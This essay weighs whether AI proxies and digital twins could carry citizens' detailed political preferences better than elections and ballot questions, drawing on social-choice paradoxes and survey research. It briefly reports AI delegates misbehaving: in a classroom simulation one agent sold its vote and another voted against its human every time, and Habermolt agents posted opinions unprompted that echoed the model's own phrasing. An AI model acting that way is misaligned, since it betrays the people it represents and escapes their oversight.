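# AI and the collection of citizens' political preferences: can it do better than elections and ballot questions?

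## The proposal that AI should carry citizens' detailed views into politics

Citizens in a democracy tell the government what they want mainly by voting. They usually choose a party or a candidate, and in some places they also vote yes or no on fixed proposals, called ballot questions. Both methods work for millions of people and count everyone equally, but they collect very little information from each person. Some researchers and writers have proposed that AI could collect more. An AI system would learn each citizen's views in detail, including what she would give up to get what she wants, and bring those views into public decisions.

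A voter might want better hospitals and be willing to pay an extra one per cent of her income in tax for them, but not three. The party that promises the hospitals also plans to close small schools in her district, which she opposes. Her vote for that party or its rival would count for or against the hospitals, the tax and the school closures together. A ballot question would separate the hospitals from the schools, but somebody else would choose the tax rate. If the question proposed two per cent and she voted no, nobody could tell from her ballot whether she wanted a smaller rise or thought the hospitals were already good enough.

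Her case also helps define some terms. Her preferences are the outcomes she would choose over others, together with the trade-offs she would accept. Elicitation means finding these out by asking her, observing her choices or inferring them. No system could ask her about everything, so most versions of the proposal also need extrapolation, which means predicting her view on one question (a new clinic, say) from her answers to others. Her views must then be combined with everyone else's. An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns many people's preferences into one result, and the most familiar is majority voting. Deliberation, by contrast, is the exchange of reasons among citizens, through which they may change their minds. Most recent versions of the proposal use a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can read, write and converse, such as the one behind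 ChatGPT.

### Hidalgo's augmented democracy

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of software that acts for citizens in politics to writing on "e-democracy" in 2005. Later authors keep returning to the version that César Hidalgo, a physicist then at the MIT Media Lab, presented in a 2018 TED talk and called augmented democracy.

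Hidalgo began with turnout, which had a median of 67% in presidential elections around the world over thirty years and was 24% in New York's most recent mayoral election. He partly blamed representatives, who come as "packages" full of compromises and give anyone who wants to capture a democracy a single point of attack. He thought it naive to replace them by having people vote directly on laws, because no citizen has time to study every bill. In one two-year term, the US House considered more than 6,000 bills and the Senate more than 3,000. He called this shortage of time and attention a "cognitive bandwidth problem" and proposed giving each citizen a software agent that reads every bill for her, which would create a senate with as many senators as citizens.

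*Augmented Democracy*, a set of answers to questions that Hidalgo published the following year, explained how a trial system would work. A user fills in questionnaires and can add data she already produces, such as her reading habits or purchases. She picks a prediction algorithm from an open marketplace and can switch at any time. The algorithm combines her data with information about a bill before parliament to predict how she would vote on it. Hidalgo calls this personal model a digital twin. The user corrects the twin when its predictions are wrong and decides how much freedom it has, from asking her every time to running on autopilot. The system adds up the predictions to estimate how much support the bill would have had among all the system's users. Each user keeps her data in her own store, on the model of email, so that no single company holds all the data.

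Hidalgo's evidence that attention is the real constraint came from websites where people could already take part directly. Madrid let residents decide on 30 million euros of public investment, but only a few proposals drew more than a few dozen votes. A Chilean site where the public can vote on senate bills had run for over a decade and got a few thousand votes per bill. The Madrid case counts against a simpler explanation for such low numbers, that people ignore votes they expect to change nothing, because real money was at stake there.

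He asked only for unofficial experiments with no legal force, in universities, libraries and charities. He conceded that most people are not prepared to make complex political decisions and that algorithms have biases. He also conceded that the technology was not ready, and he found the two "personal robots" in his home that could talk less dependable than the third, a coffee machine.

In his doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, which includes a test of such twins on Brazilian volunteers, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) argues that LLMs suit augmented democracy because they work directly on the wording of proposals and because many suppliers compete to provide them, which makes capture by any one supplier less likely. He places augmented democracy between representative and direct democracy. Parties bundle policies together partly to spare voters effort, and if software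 takes over that effort, voters can choose policies separately. He also warns that LLMs may poorly represent some groups, such as remote communities that contribute little to the training text, and that neither private nor state funding protects a model from political capture.

### The lossy bottleneck

Hidalgo's argument concerns attention. The AI researcher Tantum Collins and the security technologist Bruce Schneier later made a related argument about information in *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (2023). "Lossy" is a term from information theory for a channel that drops part of the message. Their first example is a restaurant. A kitchen could in principle cook a great many dishes, but a diner cannot discuss her tastes with the cook at length, so she picks from a menu and most of what she wanted never reaches the cook. They argue that a ballot does the same to a citizen, who cares about some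 issues more than others and about how a policy works in detail, but has to choose among two candidates or, at best, four or five. They suggest that an AI system that knew her views could argue for specific policies on her behalf, and they imagine a phone that "continually votes in your name" on questions large and small.

The analogy is imperfect because a country has only one income tax and one hospital budget, whereas Collins and Schneier's other examples include clothes, software and music, which can be customised for each person without affecting anyone else. Even if the government knew exactly what the hospital voter and a neighbour who prefers lower taxes wanted, the two would still disagree. Better information might reveal a compromise that both would accept, but when it doesn't, somebody has to choose a rule for combining their preferences, and the essay doesn't propose one.

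Collins addresses this difficulty in a longer piece, *Democracy on Mars 3*, which imagines settlers designing a government from scratch. He points out that a ballot doesn't record why a voter prefers an option, what she would give up for it, or how long she has held the view. He also notes that people often want things that conflict, such as lower taxes and better schools, and rarely have reason to work out which they want more. An AI adviser could explain the conflict and ask how much each goal matters, as a doctor does with a patient who wants both a non-invasive treatment and a fast recovery. Collins answers the objection that officials can already learn all this from opinion polls by noting that polls do not bind anyone and that even dictators run them.

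Collins and Schneier accept that an AI with such intimate knowledge of people threatens their privacy, that democracy needs human deliberation, and that no clear path leads from today's institutions to the ones they imagine, which they still called science fiction in 2023. Collins adds that bias could tilt the advice in ways users never notice, and that the line between helping someone face a contradiction and talking them into a new opinion is hard to draw. A central system would also be an obvious target for attackers. He admits that designers would have to choose a goal for aggregating preferences, such as following the median voter or maximising average welfare, and that no choice satisfies every reasonable demand. His more basic reservation is that a platform that deals only with separate individuals misses much of what theorists value in democracy, such as mutual respect and a common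 identity.

### Schneier and Sanders on AI proxies

An AI proxy is an AI system that states positions, argues or votes on behalf of a particular citizen. In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2025) introduce the idea by describing the shortcomings of ballot questions. A legislature can amend a bill, trade one clause for another and vote again, but voters can only accept or reject a fixed text. If the wording is slightly off, a popular policy can fail, and it may be years before another attempt.

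At first the proxy would only advise. It could then answer for the citizen wherever her voting history and past conversations make her position clear, and ask her where they don't. Ballots could then run to hundreds of items. "Far more speculatively", in the authors' words, citizens could authorise proxies to cast their votes. Questions would no longer need to be yes-or-no, because a proxy can work through a long menu of options at any time of year. For the hospital voter, the menu might list several tax rates, each with the hospital spending it would fund. The most radical version is a legislature of millions of proxies that debate and vote, but check with their owners on the issues those owners care about most. Schneier and Sanders mention generative social choice, in which AI drafts proposals meant to win wide agreement, as an early tool of this kind.

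They acknowledge that the scheme depends on "an awful lot" of ifs. A proxy might misunderstand its owner, favour the views of the company that built it, or be hacked. To catch wrong extrapolations, they suggest that the proxy guess the citizen's answer to a new question and show her the guess. Her correction would improve its model of her and help it decide how often to check. This protects only citizens who look at the guesses. The concern they call most foundational is that people do not start with finished political preferences but form them through education, discussion and debate, and may lose the habit if proxies debate for them. They offer no remedy for this, but write that perhaps people will use AI only to help them deliberate, which would rule out most of the scheme.

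### Four roles for the AI

All of these proposals move between quite different jobs for the AI, and the evidence for one job may apply little to another. It helps to sort the jobs by how much the citizen hands over to the AI.

A citizen delegates least to AI when it only summarises opinion for officials, who then decide. Japan's Team Mirai, a party founded in 2025, works roughly like this. According to Existential Hope's *Supercooperation* workshop takeaways, a citizen describes a problem to the party's chatbot, which asks follow-up questions and drafts a proposal. If enough people back the draft, the party's lawmakers may submit it to the legislature. The party won eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026. A forum post, *LLMs may enable direct democracy at scale*, goes further and proposes that an LLM merge everyone's free-text views into a single "Collective Views" document. But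 summaries also lose detail. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that every act of compression determines what becomes visible and what disappears. A summary that reports broad public support for hospitals could easily omit the hospital voter's limit of one per cent.

An AI adviser helps a citizen decide how to vote but doesn't vote for her. People already use chatbots this way. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a West Virginian who usually votes Republican, avoids candidates from the Make America Great Again movement and calls himself left on immigration. He spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT, which offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose but not to tell him how to vote. Rafael Batista, a researcher NPR interviewed, warned that such conversations can reinforce a voter's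 existing leanings, making him more confident without teaching him much. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, also reported on the eve of the election that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Even with a flawless adviser, Johnson could express his mixture of views only by choosing one name per race.

A proxy that asks the citizen when it is unsure answers routine questions itself. To be safe, it must recognise when its predictions are poor, which is harder than predicting well. If it is confident in a wrong prediction, it will answer without asking the citizen.

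Citizens delegate the most when a proxy votes for them without being asked. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that comes close to this, although its debates are not binding. Each user's agent interviews her and keeps notes. At set intervals, the software looks through the open debates, joins those for which it rates its notes as sufficient, writes an opinion in her name and ranks the competing statements. She may not know that the debate exists. She can correct everything afterwards, and a weekly email prompts her to, yet only 8 of the 91 users whose site-hosted agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one. This figure alone doesn't show whether the others were satisfied or inattentive. More worryingly, in one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote unprompted began with the same phrase, which suggests that they reflected the model's own habits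 instead of the users' views.

AI delegates could also fail in cruder ways. The political scientist Andrew Hall, quoted in Import AI (2026), hopes for a "tireless, automated delegate" that could suggest how to vote or even make policy under human supervision. When his students simulated a legislature of such agents, one agent sold its vote on every proposal and another voted against its human's preferences on every issue, Hall writes in *Training AI to Govern for Us*. This was a classroom exercise, so it doesn't show how often such failures would happen.

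An experiment by Anthis and colleagues offers some evidence on how much people want to delegate to AI. In it, 746 people in the United States took part in three ways of dividing an AI safety budget among four priorities. Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an AI agent interviewed them and then spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI took their input and wrote the policy alone. The stakes were low, and "joining the discussion" meant talking to AI agents, so the ranking may not hold for a town meeting. The researchers recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it.

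### The chain of claims

Each step of the full proposal depends on the ones before it. If the hospital voter has no settled view on tax, for example, an AI that reports one has made it up, and carefully combining it with other people's views does not correct the error. The table lists the claims and how far each role depends on them.

| Claim | Summary for officials | Adviser | Proxy that asks when unsure | Proxy that votes unasked |
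|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballots lose information that matters | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Citizens have the missing preferences | yes | partly | yes | yes |
| AI can elicit them | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AI can predict the rest | no | partly | partly | yes |
| The results can be combined | partly | no | yes | yes |
| The system resists manipulation | partly | partly | yes | yes |
| The outcome is legitimate and leaves deliberation intact | partly | partly | yes | yes |

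A weak role needs fewer links to hold than a strong one. An adviser is useful even if ballots lose nothing important, it can help a citizen who has not yet made up her mind, and the ordinary count still combines the votes. A summary for officials needs no predictions about questions that nobody asked, and officials can discard a bad one. A proxy that votes without asking the citizen needs every link to hold for each citizen separately, because a system with good average accuracy can still get some people wrong every time. The weak roles also achieve less, since only the proxies would carry the hospital voter's one per cent all the way into a decision.

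Besides the AI's role, it matters whether its output is legally binding or only informs the people who decide. Hidalgo's twins could vote on every bill without asking the citizens they represent and still do little harm if no one had to obey the result. Even a simple summary of public comments would need much stronger support if a law required ministers to follow it.

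## What elections and ballot questions leave out

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing among four parties conveys at most 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one of the four. A voter who took a position on thirty yes-or-no issues could convey up to 30 bits, enough to distinguish about a billion sets of views. The real figure would be lower because people's views on different issues tend to be correlated. If every voter agreed with one of the four parties on all thirty issues, a vote for that party would convey all thirty of the voter's positions.

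Voters don't fall neatly into groups that answer every ballot question the same way. In November 1990, Californians faced 28 statewide ballot questions, called propositions. In a study published in 1998, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker examined about 1.8 million of the ballots from Los Angeles County. The most common choices were to leave all 28 propositions blank (1.75% of voters) and to vote no on all of them (1.72%). Only 0.29% followed the *Los Angeles Times* recommendations on every proposition. Voting yes on everything came ninth, with 0.20%, so more than nine in ten voters gave a set of answers that at most one voter in 500 shared. Some of that variety must come from haste or guesswork, so it doesn't prove that people held 28 considered views.

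A count of bits also doesn't show whether the missing information would change any decision, which depends on what is missing. Elections bundle issues together, while ballot questions separate them but don't let a voter make her answer to one depend on the result of another. Neither method usually records how strongly she feels, and neither lets her choose an unlisted option.

### Bundling

Suppose two parties, X and Y, take opposite positions on three issues, and each of five voters supports the party she agrees with on most of them.

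| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| 3 | Y | X | X | X |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Majority | Y, 3 to 2 | Y, 3 to 2 | Y, 3 to 2 | X, 3 to 2 |

A party can win an election and enact three policies even though most voters oppose each one. This is called the Ostrogorski paradox. Grandi (2014), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, traces it to a 1902 treatise in which Ostrogorski criticised party-based representation and argued for more direct forms of democracy. Rae and Daudt named the paradox in 1976.

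If the voters had decided each issue separately, Y's position would have won all three votes, and voters 1, 2 and 3 would each have lost on two issues out of three. Most voters would therefore prefer party X's whole programme to the result of their own issue-by-issue votes. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) uses the same pattern of five voters to illustrate this reversal, known as Anscombe's paradox. The voters side with Y on nine of their fifteen individual positions, but three of the five prefer X's programme. Deciding issues separately is an improvement only for someone who thinks that majorities should prevail on each issue, even when most people lose more often than they win.

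The reversal can happen only when votes are fairly close. An older result, which Baharav and colleagues extend, rules it out when the majorities on the issues average at least 75%. In the table, every majority is 60%.

*It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, 2023) examines how bundling affects larger groups. With randomly generated opinions, a single vote on a whole bundle served the group slightly better than a coin toss. Randomly splitting the bundle into smaller ones helped, but with diminishing returns, as four bundles gave about twice the benefit of one.

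Bundling proposals produces much worse results if the person designing the bundles wants unpopular outcomes. In one example, seven voters vote on a package of nine proposals. Each voter likes four and dislikes five, so they all reject the package, even though seven of the nine proposals have majority support.

To test this on real opinions, Jones and colleagues assembled 1,000 imaginary committees of 31 people from a 2020 survey of American voters and searched for the most harmful way to group 11 political issues. In every committee, the designer could defeat the majority on more than half the issues, usually seven or eight. The researchers had excluded anyone who was neutral on any issue, so these committees were more opinionated than the public.

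The designer also had to know every member's views. Party leaders and committee chairs already know much about their colleagues' views, but an AI system that recorded every citizen's preferences would provide such knowledge about the whole electorate. Jones and colleagues recommend that a group with such complete records use them to decide issue by issue, instead of giving them to someone who sets the agenda.

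### Linked issues

Voting separately on each issue works best when voters have separable preferences, meaning that what a voter wants on one issue doesn't depend on how the others turn out. *Cubic Preferences and the Character Admissibility Problem* (2018) describes an exception, a voter who supports a higher property tax only if a plan to improve the roads also passes. The hospital voter would have the same problem if the tax rise and the hospital spending were two questions on one ballot. If she voted yes to both and only the tax rise passed, she would pay more tax without getting the hospital spending.

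Lacy and Niou (2000) showed in *A Problem with Referendums* that such votes can produce the combination that every voter likes least, even with only three voters and three proposals. A textbook chapter, *Trouble in Direct Democracy*, illustrates this with three roommates who are considering a grill, a foosball table and faster internet. They like all three purchases but doubt that they can afford them together. Suppose that buying everything is each roommate's last choice and that their first choices are as follows.

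| Voter | Grill | Foosball table | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Result | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 |

All three purchases pass, which is the outcome the roommates all like least, even less than buying nothing. The example assumes each roommate votes for her favourite combination. Any one of them could have prevented this result by voting no to everything, but only if she had foreseen how the other two would vote.

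The 1990 California ballots show a milder problem. None of the 1.8 million ballots matched the winning combination on all 28 propositions, which is unsurprising because there are 268 million possible combinations of yes and no. The votes on three environmental bond issues are better evidence. Voters in the county approved two and rejected one, a combination that fewer than 6% chose, while 26% voted for all three and 25% for none. But the ballots recorded votes, not rankings. Someone who voted for all three bonds may well have been content with two, so Brams and colleagues did not find a real case of an outcome that everybody disliked. They also found the pattern in the US House of Representatives, which in 1993 passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, although only 18% of members voted for both.

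Researchers disagree about how common linked preferences are. Jones and colleagues cite research finding that preferences are separable, or unlinked, more often than not, even on related subjects such as abortion access and welfare payments to families. Xia, Lang and Ying, in *Sequential voting rules and multiple elections paradoxes*, think separability is unlikely in practice, partly because separable rankings are a tiny fraction of all possible rankings. That is weaker evidence, because people don't pick their rankings at random. Public spending is probably the main exception to separability, since each project uses money that could have gone to another.

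One remedy is to let people vote on whole combinations, but each added proposal doubles the number of combinations, so ten proposals give 1,024. Another is to hold the votes one at a time and announce each result before the next vote. Lacy and Niou found that this prevents the outcome that everyone ranks last. Xia and colleagues point out that people may still have to vote on one issue before they know the result of another that affects their choice. The method works well only if the votes can be ordered so that nobody has this problem. The hospital voter would want the hospitals decided before the tax, while a neighbour who would approve the hospitals only at a low tax rate would want the tax decided first. An ordinary ballot has no place for such conditions, though each voter could state theirs in a sentence.

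### Intensity

A voter who slightly prefers one option has the same influence as a voter whose livelihood depends on the other. In 2006 the computer scientists Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion, a measure of how much welfare can be lost as a result. They assume that each voter gets some amount of value from each option, and that ballots record only part of this information. An option's total welfare is the sum of its values to all voters. A voting rule's distortion is the total welfare of the best option divided by that of the option the rule selects, in the worst case.

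Suppose 100 voters choose between A and B, and each voter's values for the two options add up to 1. Fifty-one voters value A at 0.51 and B at 0.49, so they hardly mind which wins. The other 49 value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins by 51 votes to 49, but its total welfare is 51 × 0.51 = 26.01, while B's is 51 × 0.49 + 49 × 1 = 73.99, about 2.8 times as much.

If each voter's values for the options add up to 1, the loser of a majority vote between two options can provide at most three times as much total value as the winner. At least half the voters support the winner, and each of those supporters values it at 0.5 or more, so it provides at least a quarter of the total value. With four options and one vote per person, the ratio can approach 9, because an option can win with little more than a quarter of the votes, from people who value it at little more than 0.25.

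These are worst cases, and they don't show how often real votes come close to them. The calculation also depends on comparing one person's values with another's. Making everyone's values add up to 1 gives each person the same total weight, but nobody can check that 0.49 means the same to two people. Some democrats would reject the aim itself, because they think each citizen should have an equal say however strongly she feels, and that a passionate minority has no right to overrule a lukewarm majority. Those who accept the aim still have to deal with people exaggerating how much they care.

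When voters differ in how much they care about each issue, it is also harder to put together a programme that respects majority opinion on each one. Baharav and colleagues prove that if all voters agree on how important each issue is, there is always a programme that follows the majority on issues carrying more than half the total importance and would not lose a vote against its exact opposite. If voters hold even two different views of how important the issues are, there may be no such programme. They cite a 2023 Pew study in which Americans' views of which issues were important differed sharply by party.

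### Missing options

The United Kingdom's 2016 referendum on membership of the European Union asked voters to choose between remaining and leaving. Fish, Gölz and colleagues use it as an example of missing options in *Generative Social Choice* (2023). Voters couldn't choose an arrangement between full membership and a clean break, even if such a compromise would have had much more support. The ballot paper also didn't specify what kind of relationship would follow a vote to leave. Some of the 52% who voted to leave wanted to stay in the single market and others wanted to leave it, and Parliament argued for more than three years about which group's preference to follow.

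A ballot with only two options cannot show whether a compromise would have beaten both. But adding a third option can leave no clear winner, because different majorities may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Whoever writes a ballot question can take advantage of what it omits. Suppose most voters want a one per cent tax rise for hospitals and dislike overpaying as much as underpaying by the same amount. If the only alternative is no rise, they will accept any figure below two per cent. A health minister who wants as much money as possible can propose 1.9 per cent, win comfortably and claim public support for that rate. The hospital voter, whose limit is one per cent, would have to choose between nearly twice that and nothing.

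Fish and colleagues suggest that an LLM could draft options no one had thought of. But it would have to extrapolate to tell which drafts are promising, even if each citizen had described her views fully and honestly.

### How often policy matches majority opinion

Small examples show that ballots can produce unpopular policies, but not how often they do. Political scientists have tried to measure this, mainly in the United States, by checking whether each policy is the one most people prefer.

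Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, used national surveys to estimate opinion in each state on 39 policies, in areas such as abortion, law enforcement, health care and education. State policy agreed with the majority only half the time. Yet policy was also highly responsive to opinion, meaning a state was more likely to have a policy if more of its residents wanted it. Both findings could be true if, for example, states adopted a policy only when 65% of residents supported it. Policy would then follow opinion closely from state to state, but go against the majority wherever support was between 50% and 65%.

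Matsusaka (2010) compared state policy with polls on 10 prominent issues in all 50 states and found that policy matched majority opinion 59% of the time. Random choices would have matched it 50% of the time. Matsusaka (2025) compared individual legislators' votes with referendum results instead of polls. In some states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a public vote on a law the legislature has passed, so legislators and their constituents vote on the same text. An earlier version of the study, Matsusaka (2024), covered 4,094 votes by legislators on 32 laws in nine states. In both versions, legislators sided with the majority in their districts 66% of the time. People petition mostly against controversial laws, so agreement on ordinary legislation may be higher.

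*Democratic deficit on salient issues* uses newer data to confirm the overall gap between state policy and public opinion, but finds that it has narrowed somewhat on seven prominent health and immigration policies. States were more likely to bring a policy into line with opinion when the majority was large.

These findings are good evidence that American policy often differs from what majorities tell pollsters they want, but weaker evidence that uninformative ballots are the cause. Lax and Phillips estimated opinion from existing surveys, and a state government could have done the same. Where officials know what the majority wants and do something else because of party loyalty, lobbying or their own convictions, more detailed information about public opinion may not change much unless they are required to follow it.

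Perfect agreement between policy and majority opinion may not be possible, or desirable. Pollsters usually ask about one policy at a time, and one majority can favour hiring more teachers while another opposes the taxes to pay for them. A legislature that passes a workable budget then has to go against one of these majorities. Measures of agreement also leave out how strongly people feel, so giving way to a minority with much more at stake counts as a failure.

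### What richer ballots recover without AI

Election designers had ways to collect more information from voters long before LLMs. The table sets the main ones against the four losses.

| Ballot | Bundling | Linked issues | Intensity | Missing options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of candidates | no | no | order only | no |
| Question with several options | no | partly, if the options are packages | no | partly |
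| Participatory budgeting | yes, for the projects listed | partly, through the shared budget | partly, if voters give points | partly, if residents propose projects |
| Quadratic voting | yes | no | yes | no |

A voter can rank four candidates in 24 orders, so a ranking can carry about 4.6 bits of information, compared with 2 bits when she picks only one. Ranking also lets her support a small party without wasting her vote, but each candidate still stands for a whole programme. With only two options, a ranking adds nothing to a single vote, and A would still beat B by 51 to 49.

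A ballot question with several options could list tax rises of zero, one, two and three per cent, so the hospital voter could choose the rate she prefers. Somebody still has to choose the options, and the result can be hard to interpret. When Sweden offered three options on nuclear power in 1980, none won a majority.

In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of a city's money. Cities have usually funded projects in order of popularity until the money ran out, which can leave a large minority with nothing. In 2023, the Swiss city of Aarau instead used the method of equal shares, which gives each voter control of an equal part of the budget. If 100 voters share 100,000 francs, each controls 1,000, so 30 of them can together pay for a 30,000-franc playground even if the other 70 don't want it.

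*Generative AI Voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) uses data from Aarau to compare simple ballots with richer ones. People could name a single project, approve several, score them, or divide points among them. Their choices were about 97% consistent across formats, measured by which of two projects came out ahead. A simple ballot therefore seems to capture the order of people's preferences fairly well, at least for local projects. Points can still add information about how strong those preferences are, which this comparison doesn't measure.

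Quadratic voting deals with intensity most directly. Each person receives a budget of credits to spend across many questions, and the cost of votes on a question is the square of their number. One vote costs one credit, two cost four and three cost nine. Because each extra vote costs more than the last, it makes sense for people to buy votes roughly in proportion to how much they care. In the 51-to-49 example, the difference between A and B is worth 0.02 to each voter in the majority and 1 to each voter in the minority. If they all bought votes in those proportions, A would get 51 × 0.02 = 1.02 votes for every 49 votes for B, and B would win. This works only if the credits are also useful on other questions. If A or B were the only question, everyone would spend all their credits on it, and A would win again.

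So voters could supply much of the missing information with pencil and paper. But all these formats take effort, and voters already skip questions. On the long Californian ballot, between 7% and 16% of voters left each proposition blank. AI has the most to add on preferences that link many issues and on options that nobody has yet proposed, because even a patient voter would struggle with these.

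### The case for bundling

Bundling can also help people reach agreements that separate votes would prevent. For example, three districts might each want a clinic that costs 3 million euros, split equally among them, and is worth 5 million to the district that gets it. In separate votes, each clinic fails two to one, because the other two districts would pay 1 million each for nothing. As a package, all three clinics pass unanimously, since every district pays 3 million and gets a clinic worth 5 million. Voting on the package lets each district weigh how much it wants its own clinic against its share of the cost of all three.

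The same kind of deal can waste money. If a clinic were worth only 2.5 million to its district, two districts could vote for a pair of clinics, pay 2 million each and gain half a million each. The third district would pay 2 million and get no clinic, and the three together would lose 1 million.

Legislators can make such deals because they are few, meet repeatedly and can promise one another votes. Lacy and Niou conclude that this lets legislatures handle linked issues better than referendums do, and that referendums increase the number of participants but lower the quality of participation. Stearns (2012), in *Direct (Anti-)Democracy*, describes scholars as divided over whether legislatures or popular votes better register the intensity of preferences and encourage compromise, although he rejects the common assumption that popular votes are more democratic. AI proxies could in principle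 bargain as legislators do, but they would need information about what their owners would give up as well as what their owners want.

Elections also give voters someone to hold responsible. A party that wins on a programme of better hospitals and higher taxes has to reconcile the two, and voters can remove it if taxes rise but hospitals don't improve. If separate majorities had approved the spending and rejected the tax, voters would have nobody to remove over the shortfall. Judging a government this way takes little information. A voter who has waited too long for an operation can vote against the government by choosing one of four parties, without taking a position on thirty policies.

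Voters still judge a government's whole record with a single vote, so a government may draw the wrong lesson from a defeat. More detailed information about their preferences would help, and voters would keep the power to dismiss a government. The argument from responsibility is therefore an objection to proxies that would replace elected parties, but much less so to an AI system used to explain to those parties why they lost.

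## Whether citizens hold the detailed preferences to be collected

Richer ballots and AI systems can recover only information that voters have. Suppose an AI interviewer asks the hospital voter how much extra tax she would pay for shorter waiting times, and she answers one per cent. She may have a settled preference, because she once waited months for an operation and worked out what she could afford. She would then give much the same answer next month or to a differently worded question. Or she may never have considered the question but have a disposition to judge, meaning that she would arrive at about one per cent whenever someone explained the costs and gave her time to think. Or she may have named the first figure that came to mind, and would have said two per cent if the interviewer had mentioned two.

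The transcript would look the same whether a citizen had a settled preference, had a disposition, or made up her answer on the spot. But a system that carries her view into a decision needs her to have a settled preference or a disposition. If she made up her answer, the system would be passing on something that its own question had partly produced.

A disposition is harder to collect than a settled preference, because someone has to inform the citizen first. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes an existing method, deliberative polling, in which a random sample of people answer questions, learn about the subject, discuss it and answer again. The paper points out that the result is hypothetical, since it shows what the public would think if it were better informed. It also stresses that the setting affects what people express. A voter might vote differently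 in secret, where she is protected from pressure, than in public, where she is answerable to others.

### Unstable answers

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published results from a survey in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, 10 in 20 would have done so. If some people had firm views and the rest answered at random, then 6 of the 20 had firm views, and 7 of the other 14 repeated their earlier answer by chance. Converse estimated from voting records that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have stayed on the same side.

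Gradual changes of mind don't explain why people's answers varied, because a recent answer predicted the next one no better than an older answer did. On one question, whether government or private business should provide housing and electricity, the data almost perfectly fitted a model in which fewer than one in five people never changed their answer and everyone else answered at random.

The wording of a question also affects the answers. In the 1980s the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, asked some people about spending on "welfare" and others about spending on "assistance to the poor". About a quarter of the first group thought the country spent too little, compared with more than 60% of the second. A record of only one response could therefore be misleading, though the gap doesn't prove that people were making up their answers, since they may well have had views about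 both.

To explain both findings, Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* that most people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer according to whichever come to mind. The hospital voter might remember the waiting room one day and her tax bill the next.

Some answers change because people's preferences are more detailed than the questions. A voter might accept a tax rise if asked just after agreeing to new hospitals, but refuse it if the tax question comes first. Two survey experiments in *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* traced question-order effects to preferences like this, where a person's view on one issue depends on another. An interviewer who asked about the tax and the hospitals together would probably get a steadier answer.

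### Measurement error or missing opinions

The main rival explanation is that survey questions measure views imprecisely. People's answers could then vary while their views stay the same, just as a bathroom scale that is off by a random kilogram or two shows a different weight each morning even if the person's weight never changes. This would also explain why older answers in Converse's data predicted later ones as well as more recent answers did, since each answer would combine the same view with a new random error.

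The usual remedy is to average people's answers to several questions on the same subject, so that errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, did this with many survey questions and concluded that stable views are common, at least within broad areas of policy. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* used another statistical method on American surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s and also found stable preferences among both politically sophisticated and unsophisticated people.

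This gives the proposal limited support, because an average of ten economic questions can show that a voter leans left, which her choice of party already suggests, but not that she has a view on the fourth question. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) point out in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* that averaging also smooths out random variation from any source, including people who make up their answers.

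Freeder and colleagues used American and British surveys that also asked people where the parties or candidates stood on each issue. They averaged each person's answers to four economic questions and compared the averages from two interviews. Among people who had placed the parties or candidates correctly on all four issues, the correlation between the two averages was 0.82 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). Among those who had placed them correctly on none, it was 0.34, even though averaging should reduce random error. They conclude that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

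The people with stable views were mainly those who knew their party's position and agreed with it. Whether they had adopted the party's views or chosen a party that shared theirs, a party vote already conveys their preferences fairly well. An AI system would add more by finding what Benjamin Lauderdale and his co-authors call idiosyncratic preferences, which are stable but can't be predicted from a citizen's other views. Converse found signs of these. One person followed civil rights and ignored foreign aid, while a neighbour did the reverse. People's answers on subjects they had raised themselves during an interview were nearly as stable as their party loyalty.

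Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, removed the long gap between interviews by asking people to make the same choice between two options twice in one survey, with enough questions in between that they didn't notice the repetition. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% changed their answer. Improved wording made no significant difference, which is evidence against blaming the questions. Jenke and King also reject the idea that people lack preferences, and attribute much of the variation to randomness in how humans decide. In one experiment, they told people that candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being the better choice and asked them to vote in four such contests. Although voting for A every time was the best strategy, 45% split their votes.

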